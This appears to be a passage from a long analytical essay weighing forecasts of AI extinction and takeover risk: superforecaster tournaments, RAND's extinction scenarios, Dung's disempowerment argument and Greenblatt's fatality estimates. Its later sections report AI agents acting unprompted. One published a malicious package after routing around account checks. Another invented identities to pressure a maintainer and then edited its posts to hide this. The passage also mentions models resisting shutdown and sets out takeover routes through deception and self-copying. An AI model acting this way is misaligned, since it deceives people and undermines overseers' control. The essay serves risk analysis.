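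Each group would learn most from finding out that people like themselves had changed their minds. The skeptics would raise their estimate tenfold if superforecasters became worried, but would not change it at all if alignment researchers became less worried. This is reasonable if they think superforecasters respond to good evidence, but it also means that both groups could keep their views because each is waiting for its own side to change first. Paul Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers, has given the worried group no reason to worry less. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control of AI very soon.

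The test for self-copying was among the questions most likely to reduce the disagreement between the groups, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

### Why nobody should expect to become more worried

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) describes a common pattern in which a company releases a better AI model, people try it, and many who had not been worried about AI become much more worried. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they had expected AI to get that good, they should have been worried already.

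The reason is that a consistent person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might have later, with each one weighted by how likely they are to end up with it. For a single possible event, this means:

credence now = (chance of the event × credence if it happens) + (chance it doesn't happen × credence if it doesn't)

Suppose someone gives AI extinction a 1% chance, but would move to 50% if they saw an AI run a large company without human help. Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. This person thinks that humanity dies out in ten of them. They also think that it dies out in half of the futures in which an AI runs a large company. There can be at most 20 such futures, because half of 20 already accounts for all ten extinctions. They must therefore think that the chance of seeing an AI run a large company is at most 2%:

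0.01 ÷ 0.50 = 0.02

A 2% chance of ever seeing an AI run a company is too high unless the person would be certain of survival if that never happened. If they would still put the risk at 0.5% in that case, the limit on that chance falls to about 1%. To be consistent, someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of seeing such an AI, and would then raise their estimate of the risk to 50%, should put the risk today at 15% or more, not 1%.

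This is a problem for people who raise the implausibility objection mainly because powerful AI feels like science fiction. Carlsmith asks them to imagine how worried they would be if such a machine were in front of them. If they expect to see one, they should already feel much of that worry.

The rule applies only to changes of mind that the evidence justifies. Cegłowski, who sometimes pulled over at night sure that a UFO was about to take him, might reasonably expect a clever demonstration to frighten him more than it should. He would not need to raise his estimate in advance, but he would have to discount his fear when the demonstration came.

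A person's worry can also rise steadily for years without any mistake. Pruss (2023) retells a story by the philosopher Alan Hájek, in which a cable engineer will come at some point between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. At 8 the customer thinks morning and afternoon equally likely. If each hour is equally likely and nobody has come by 10, the chance of an afternoon visit has risen to two-thirds, and it keeps rising until noon. The average is still right, because there was a one in four chance that the engineer would come before 10 and the afternoon figure would drop to zero:

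(0.75 × 2/3) + (0.25 × 0) = 0.5

*Somewhat against “just update all the way”* makes a related point about people who have slowly become more worried about AI. Any new model could have been seriously disappointing, which would have sharply lowered their estimate of the risk. The steady rise in their estimate is suspicious only if they had been sure all along that the models would keep improving.

The rule also defends the skeptics in the paired study against the charge that they are stubborn. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that testers would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, and would raise their estimate to 1% if that happened. That chance is well within the limit. But to be consistent, skeptics must also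 stand by their forecasts about the near future. If several events that they called very unlikely happen within a few years, they will have to admit that something was wrong with the view behind their estimate.

### An Olympiad gold medal at 2.3%

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. One was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' median date for a gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

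Both groups also underestimated AI on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these three questions and the Olympiad question, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Someone who had trusted both groups equally about the pace of AI should now trust the experts more, and the Olympiad result alone favours them by nearly four to one.

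The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies other than AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The skeptics' assumption that the world changes slowly therefore worked well for most questions but badly for AI.

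AI has continued to advance faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares predictions with the past 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems worth $1 million each, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them. A year earlier, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had given a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but still gave AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the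 end of 2027. However, he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or GDP.

### From missed forecasts to extinction

Participants who did better on the tournament's 38 questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of AI risk than those who did worse. The tournament therefore doesn't support the conclusion that people who were so wrong about the Olympiad must also be wrong about extinction.

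The paired study addressed mathematics more directly, and neither group thought that mathematical ability had much to do with whether AI would kill people. The median skeptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would be 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it did not. The worried group's median was slightly lower if AI solved them.

Fast AI progress should move some skeptics more than others, depending on how they arrived at their low estimate. Two skeptics, Anna and Ben, might both put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.1%. Anna thinks dangerously powerful AI has only a 1% chance of arriving by then, but a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does. Ben thinks it has a 90% chance of arriving, but only about a 0.11% chance of killing everyone if it does. If recent progress convinces both of them that such AI is certain to arrive by 2100, Anna's estimate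 rises a hundredfold, to 10%, while Ben's rises to about 0.11%.

Like Ben, the skeptics in the study thought AI would probably surpass people at most kinds of thinking by 2100. But several, like Anna, thought that really dangerous systems would come later. One said their view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. For a skeptic who relies on that delay, evidence that AI is developing several times faster than expected is a good reason to expect some of the danger sooner. Progress in mathematics alone is weaker evidence than progress in robotics would be, because some skeptics thought AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm.

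The missed forecasts also give skeptics less reason to trust their own sense of what is realistic. The misses were nearly all in the same direction, which matters more than any single surprise, since anyone who gives 43 events a 2.3% chance each should expect about one to happen. Skeptics who conclude that they might have misjudged AI more broadly will find it hard to keep their estimate of the risk near zero. If they allow a one in 20 chance that the worried group's 20% is right, their own estimate must be at least 1%.

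### Forecasts in 2026

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute again surveyed its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, over nine months, superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society about twice as much as experts had. Experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had measured an AI at three hours and six minutes on the same measure.

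A few weeks later the panel forecast the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, with the same threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall forecasts, along with those of four leading AI models.

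| Who made the forecast | AI catastrophe by 2050 | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' overall figures lie between their figures for slow and rapid progress, as the rule about future credence requires. Their answers also imply that they should become more worried as rapid progress looks more likely.

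The 5% figure is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave for the same kind of catastrophe in the 2022 tournament, even though AI has since improved faster than most people expected. The most likely explanation is that the institute asked different people, which is a reason to specify which experts are meant when quoting expert opinion on AI risk.

The AI models' answers deserve some attention, because in July 2026 an AI matched superforecasters on the institute's test of ordinary questions. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to learn how well this skill carries over to other kinds of question. The models have also learned from what people have written about AI risk, so their answers may partly repeat it.

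Estimates of extinction are lower. In March 2026, users of the prediction website Metaculus put the chance that humanity will be extinct or almost extinct by 2100 at about 5%, and AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). That 3% is close to what AI experts said in the tournament, and about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

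### Whether governments should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on these figures in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that forecasters have no suitable set of similar cases to count, as insurers do for car accidents, and no well-tested theory to calculate from, as astronomers do for the paths of asteroids. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it makes it look more precise than it is.

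A good record on ordinary questions does not solve the problem. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none happens, the result favours the second forecaster by only about two and a half to one, and nobody can collect even that much evidence about human extinction.

The wording of a question can also affect the estimates. In the institute's survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on superforecasters and experts, who are more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

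Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 3% as a measurement, and the same is true of 0.1%. A government that ignores AI risk because the numbers are unreliable is still acting as if the risk were small. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, defends publishing the figures because they let people see where they disagree. People can see this even if all the figures are wrong.

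Many decisions don't depend on the exact probability. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk from AI turned out to be negligible. One skeptic in the paired study wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

That does not work for policies that do great harm. In the earlier example, a ban on very powerful AI would cause 100 million deaths by preventing cures, so it was worthwhile only if it removed a risk of more than 1.25%. The worried group's estimate of 20% is far above that threshold, and the skeptics' 0.12% is far below it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government restricting people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch is a poor reason.

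Governments could avoid choosing between the two figures by agreeing now on restrictions that take effect only if testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. People who disagree about extinction could still check whether testers had found this. The median skeptic put the chance of it happening by 2030 at 1%, so skeptics should expect to lose very little by agreeing.

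## Whether AI could kill every last person, and whether the argument needs it

Most of the skeptics in the paired study expected AI to become extremely capable but doubted that it would cause a catastrophe. Someone can hold both views by thinking that killing everyone would be too hard even for an extremely capable AI. The AI critic Gary Marcus, for example, asks for a credible account of how AI could do it. An AI would have to reach all eight billion people, including those on remote islands and in polar research stations. In 2025, three researchers at RAND investigated whether it could.

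### RAND's three scenarios

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate heating of the climate. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, led the team that wrote it, which also included an engineer and a mathematician, and he describes their work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. Then they tried to prove themselves wrong. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so the collapse of society was not enough. They also set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could.

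Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer thinks that even if an AI somehow launched them all, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team considered whether AI might start such a war by being given a part in launch decisions by a government, deceiving the people who make those decisions, or taking control of the weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

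That finding is about the world in 2025. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the team thought that safeguards prevented AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", but that this could change if governments brought AI into the chain of decisions. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, says in The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* that today's weapons probably could not cause human extinction, but that a country could apparently build an arsenal that might.

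Vermeer and his colleagues were less reassuring about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, but they thought engineered diseases could probably be deadlier than that. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they heard about the outbreak, because an AI would have to infect them or kill them some other way. The team could not determine whether engineered disease was a likely route to extinction and did not rule it out.

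Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a "true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, although it was unclear what AI would contribute. Vermeer says the amount needed weighs less than the plastic the world makes each year. The scenario is therefore physically possible, but an AI would have to hide an industry of roughly that scale from international monitors.

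The team concluded that in all three scenarios an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult. But he also thinks that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, and that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone.

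This is a problem for the implausibility objection, because three skeptics started with its main factual claim, looked for counterexamples, and ended up unwilling to call the conclusion absurd. But it gives proponents little support either. Vermeer opposes stopping AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather have fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. A Lancet study seems to take a similar view. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that the study names malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century but describes their likelihood as low.

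### The last 800,000 people

Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 people out of eight billion, a disease would have to kill 99.99995% of them. It would also have to infect nearly everyone, because if one person in 1,000 never caught it, eight million would survive, however deadly it was. Skeptics are therefore right that a plan for killing 99% of people may be very far from one for killing everyone.

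People who write about AI risk do not always distinguish between killing everyone and killing almost everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes events that kill "all or almost all humans". A disease that left 800,000 people alive would fit that description, but the RAND team would not have counted it.

In June 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, published a criticism of the study called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. One complaint was that the team had judged each method by whether it could kill everyone on its own. Combining methods could make a large difference. If two disasters each left one person in 10,000 alive, and surviving one made no difference to the chance of surviving the other, only 80 people would be left:

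8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 80

In reality, the same people would tend to survive both disasters, because someone on a remote island with plenty of stored food is well placed to survive most disasters. If one in ten survivors of the first disaster also survived the second, 80,000 people would be left. But an attacker could aim the second disaster at whoever had survived the first, which would reduce that number.

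The RAND team did consider combined attacks. Its report says that a capable adversary might realistically use several methods together, and that a disease would not have to be so deadly if another attack followed it. The team still held that nobody could cause extinction without intending to, and that even someone who intended it would face serious constraints. The critics are right, though, that the study doesn't estimate how much easier combining methods would make extinction.

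Survivors might also die out later. The RAND team also accepted that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. Judging by how long our species has lasted, natural causes probably give humanity less than a 0.1% chance of extinction per century. If survivors faced ten times that risk, or 1% per century, they would have about an 82% chance of lasting 2,000 years, but only a 12% chance if they faced a hundred times the risk. Nobody knows which figure is closer, though people survived for most of their history in small numbers and without industry.

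People who survived an AI's attack might still face the AI, unless the attack had destroyed it too. Archer (2026), in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, points out that an AI that launched every missile would wreck much of the infrastructure that keeps it running. This is why the RAND team's fourth requirement matters so much. An AI could kill all the survivors only if it didn't depend on human engineers, and then it could take as long as it needed.

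### Taking control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory also objected that nothing would limit an advanced AI to the three methods RAND had studied, because a superintelligence might think of one no researcher has. One commenter replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should describe at least one other strategy it could use.

The commenter's demand is reasonable, because anyone can add unknown methods to any story of doom, and their probability is as hard to estimate as that of the skeptic's catch-all, "something else saves us". But a failed search for a method, like a passed safety test, is weak evidence if it was likely to miss the danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a workable method exists. If researchers had only a 10% chance of finding one even if it existed, because discovering it would take a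 much better mind, their failure should lower that estimate only to about 9%.

The critics' other main argument is that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the places they want to control. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940. That was about 0.013% of the population, which would be about a million people worldwide today. The critics say that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

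The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look easier than it was. It leaves out the soldiers who died in the four days of fighting before the surrender, and the Dutch gave up because they faced an army already in their country. But the general point is sound, since a conqueror only has to defeat resistance, not find every person on every island.

Another commenter complained that this "moves the goalpost", since RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. The reply was that losing control makes extinction easier. An AI that governed the world could order some people to kill others, as human rulers have done, and would not have to act quickly or in secret. This matters even for RAND's narrow question, because isolated communities are a good reason to expect survivors of a sudden attack, but a much weaker one if the attacker has centuries to look for them.

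### Leonard Dung's argument

Several philosophers who worry about AI make loss of control their main conclusion. Leonard Dung, who proposed the extra survival story in which rival AI systems hold one another back, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. By permanent disempowerment he means any state in which humanity can never again determine its own future. Extinction is one example, but a world in which people lived on as chimpanzees do now, at the mercy of a more capable species, would also qualify. His argument has five premises:

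1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, somebody will.
3. If somebody builds such AI, some of it will be misaligned, meaning that it will have goals its designers did not intend.
4. If misaligned AI of this kind exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

Dung supports the first premise by noting that AI has improved as companies have used more computing power and data, and that people control other mammals because they are cleverer. AI could also work faster than people and copy itself. For the second, he points to the money and military power at stake, and to the falling cost of computing, which will eventually let many groups build what only a few can build at first. For the third, he argues that people can't fully specify what they want and would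 have to get such an AI right the first time. For the fourth, he argues that power is useful for nearly any goal, so an AI with an unintended goal would usually have a reason to stop people from interfering.

The fifth premise is nearly true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of something only if it would succeed if it tried. Doubts about whether an AI could win are therefore doubts about the first premise. RAND's findings are somewhat relevant to that premise, since three of the team's four requirements are about what an AI can do. But the first premise is only that AI could take control permanently, so the difficulty of killing the last 800,000 people is weak evidence against it.

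Dung invites readers to put their own probabilities on the premises. Someone who gives each of the first four a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, and treats the fifth as certain will get about 13%:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

Dung considers this a lower bound, because people might also use AI to disempower humanity on purpose. The fourth premise is perhaps the easiest to doubt. Dung admits that human motives are a jumble of competing drives, and that if AI minds were similar, nobody could cleanly infer that they would seek power. He replies that unpredictable motives are not a good reason to expect kindness either.

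Dung expects disempowerment to end in extinction. He argues that an AI might want the land and resources people need to live, and that killing people would stop them from interfering. He also finds it hard to see why an AI that did not need human workers would keep people alive.

### Losing influence without a fight

People could lose control to AI even if no AI attacked anyone or wanted power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need them to do the work and buy the products, and governments need them to pay taxes. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

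If AI could do almost every job better and more cheaply, companies that kept human workers and managers would lose to companies that didn't. Governments would come to rely on taxes from AI profits and would have less reason to care what their citizens wanted. People could try to protect their position through politics, but the companies that gained from AI could use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think that losing influence over the economy, the state or culture would weaken people's influence over the other two, until nobody could reverse the process.

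Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but have less and less say. For example, if people's total income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of all income would fall to a fiftieth of what it had been. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can no longer afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction.

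This story avoids most of what makes people call AI extinction absurd. It has no robot army or secret plan, and each step is an ordinary decision by a manager, a voter or a minister. But it requires billions of people to let it happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises it for including only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks people who saw themselves losing influence would organise and fight back, so the steady slide that Kulveit and colleagues describe could instead branch or reverse. He cites a historian of war who compares a new technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

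Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, and they answer that people would lose the means to resist as they lost influence. That may be true late in the process, but it is less convincing for the early years, when people would still have votes, jobs and the ability to strike. Jedlička does expect the transition to involve serious conflict, and he thinks fear of powerful AI could disrupt society before such AI arrives. His criticism is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but proponents only need to show that it is fairly likely.

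### How many people would die in a takeover

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI takes over the world, and a 10% chance that a takeover kills everyone. The chance of extinction is then 2%:

0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of taking over, and 10% of takeovers would kill everyone. The chance of extinction is then 2%, and there is an 18% chance that AI is in charge and at least some people are alive. If a skeptic shows that only 1% of takeovers would kill everyone, the chance of extinction falls to 0.2%, but the chance of a takeover is still 20%.

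The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the second of these numbers in Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guesses that if misaligned AI seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, and the chance of literal extinction within 300 years would be about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The table shows how he arrives at the 25%.

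| Cause of death | Chance that it leads to extinction |
|---|---|
| AI expands its industry until people can't live on Earth | 15% |
| Killing people helps AI to take power or keep it | 5% |
| AI wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% |
| Total | about 25% |

If he is right, 75% of takeovers leave survivors, and he expects about 35% of people to die in those cases. Adding the two groups gives his overall figure:

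0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.5

Greenblatt disagrees with Dung about why an AI would keep people alive. He accepts that an AI with all the power and no interest in people would end up killing them, much as builders destroy an anthill. But he thinks saving them would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and that it would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually gather from space. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them, though perhaps in a shelter on a ruined planet.

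He puts the chance that an AI would have at least this small motive at about 85%. Training might have given it some concern for people, or it might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for sparing them. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at 20%, for instance because the AI was in a hurry or was competing with others. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70%.

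A commenter on the notes agreed with the reasoning but gave no more than a 10–15% chance that the AI would care about people at all. The commenter argued that an AI aligned well enough to care probably wouldn't take over in the first place. If the chance of caring were 10% instead of 85%, the chance that such a motive saves people would fall from about 70% to 8%, and extinction would be the usual result of a takeover. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a guess about the leftover preferences of an AI that nobody has built.

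In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks Greenblatt puts too much weight on outcomes in which AI kills a large share of humanity and spares the rest. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately. Either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He compares this to air accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He estimates a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo.

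Levin says this means that about 89% of people would die in a takeover on average. That figure follows if takeovers make up the last two groups, which add up to 37%, and if half the population dies in the middle one:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.89

Levin thinks most AI takeovers would kill nearly everyone, which would make the distinction between takeover and extinction matter less than it seems, while Greenblatt thinks most would leave many survivors. Either view gives governments strong reasons to prevent a takeover. If the chance of takeover is 20%, Greenblatt's figures imply about 800 million expected deaths and Levin's about 1.4 billion.

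### Whether disempowerment is a change of subject

Skeptics can fairly complain when someone claims that AI will kill everyone, is told that this would be very difficult, and then says they really meant loss of control. But many proponents, including Cappelen and colleagues, counted loss of control as well as extinction from the start, and so did the 2024 survey of AI researchers. These proponents have not changed their claim, though people who quote them as predicting that everyone will die have misreported them.

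A broader definition of existential risk may include less alarming outcomes. At a panel covered by The Debrief, Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND said that AI could be an existential risk without killing anyone, if people stopped doing anything meaningful or lost touch with one another. A rich, peaceful and lonely world might meet that description. Most people would dislike such a world, but they would give up far less to avoid it than to avoid extinction.

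Proponents therefore have to multiply the harm of each outcome by the probability of that same outcome. In the example with a 20% chance of takeover and a 2% chance of extinction, they can't multiply 20% by eight billion and claim 1.6 billion expected deaths. The 2% chance of extinction accounts for 160 million. How many deaths the other takeovers add depends on whether the AI is violent, and in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, it might kill nobody. Skeptics have to be equally careful, because showing that some people would survive does not show that they would be free.

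*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and argues that each needs its own evidence. Even a terrible war would not show that everyone would die. Similarly, handing important decisions to machines would not show that people had lost power for good, since they might still be able to change their minds and replace the machines. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why people would have no way to regain power.

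Extinction is one form of permanent disempowerment, so disempowerment is at least as probable as extinction. It also seems less absurd, since people have conquered one another throughout history. But no conqueror has ruled the whole world or ruled forever. Germany lost control of the Netherlands after five years because it was defeated by countries it had not conquered. Human rulers have also needed their subjects' work, which gave the subjects some power over them. History therefore makes it easy to believe that an AI could take control of some people, but gives much less reason to think it could control everyone permanently.

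Dung's comparison with animals is a better precedent for permanent loss. Gorillas have no prospect of taking back the forests people have cleared, and people did not need to hate gorillas to clear them. Skeptics dispute whether AI will ever be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of gorillas, so the comparison can't settle the matter on its own.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to quantify such comparisons, including the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. The average probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on how he combined them. The average estimated share of humanity's present resources that AI would control was much higher, at about 16–26%. He describes the exercise as rough and dependent on many subjective choices. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent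 disempowerment, to lie between the two ranges, because AI could control a lot without controlling everything or keeping it forever.

A skeptic who accepts that conquest has precedents can still argue that permanent disempowerment is unlikely because people would regain control. Suppose the skeptic gives AI a 20% chance of taking over at some point. If people would win back power after three takeovers in four, the chance of permanent disempowerment is 5%. For that chance to be 0.1%, people would have to win back power 199 times out of 200.

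## Software that cannot touch anyone and can be switched off

Many skeptics think people would never need to win back power from an AI, because a program has no body and so can't hurt anyone, and because somebody could switch it off if it did cause trouble. If either claim were true of every AI, no AI could destroy humanity, and the second premise of the AI extinction argument would be false. The claims need separate answers, since software that can do harm from a distance may still have a working off switch.

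### Getting a cat into a carrier

In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski asks how Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could devote his whole career to studying cats, but if the cat didn't want to go in, he couldn't force it. Cegłowski thinks a new AI would have the same problem, because it would run on a server and have to persuade people to do things for it. It might not be good at persuasion, since a mind far more intelligent than ours may be no better at thinking like a person than we are at thinking like a cat.

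Cegłowski adds that having a body might not help an AI much. Albert Einstein could have grabbed his cat, but he would have been relying on his muscles rather than his intelligence, and the cat could have fought hard. In the 1930s the Australian army used machine guns against emus to help farmers, but the emus scattered and the army failed to defeat them.

MIRI replies that an AI could get a cat into a carrier by hiring someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. With an internet connection, software can trade shares, open an email account, employ people, make phone calls, rent computers and copy its own code. People are also much easier than cats to influence with words, because people respond to reasons, wages and blackmail.

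This is a good answer to the cat example, since Hawking could have asked somebody to pick up the cat. Cegłowski's suggestion that an AI might not understand people also looks weaker than it did in 2016, because companies now train AI models on enormous amounts of human writing.

MIRI responds to the emu example by arguing that repeated contests favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. But there are still plenty of rats, which gives some support to doubts that AI could kill everyone, though not to the claim that it couldn't hurt anyone.

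### Code that broke machines

Software has already destroyed equipment. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that had reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so the worm probably arrived on a USB stick. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, until some broke. Meanwhile, the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

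But people designed Stuxnet, probably in the United States and Israel, using detailed knowledge of the plant. Iran soon replaced the centrifuges. Causing extinction would take far more than breaking a thousand machines in one building, and an AI would also need some physical means of killing people everywhere.

Companies now sell AI agents that send emails and make purchases for their users, so software can act through other people. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the model Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious software package, though nobody had told it to. It needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, and all failed. Then it found a free email service that worked, opened the account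 and published the package.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the other test. Its *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

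Cegłowski could fairly point out that the agents failed to get either the money or the maintainer's approval. But they opened accounts, wrote to strangers and ran code on other people's computers without being superintelligent. A skeptic can still say that nothing an AI does this way would be harmful enough to threaten humanity, but that no longer follows from the fact that software has no body.

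### Why a machine might protect its switch

In *Can digital computers think?*, a 1951 talk on BBC radio, the mathematician Alan Turing said that a machine that could think might think more intelligently than people do. Even if we could keep such machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, people would feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing assumed for the sake of argument that the switch would work, and he still found the prospect worrying.

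Some people have argued that an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programmed it to want to survive. Stuart Russell answers that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so even a machine that doesn't care about its own existence has a reason to stay on. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a kind of machine that would not interfere with its off switch. Their robot's only goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

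Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which it is and decides correctly, the robot's choices have these expected values:

act at once: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = −2

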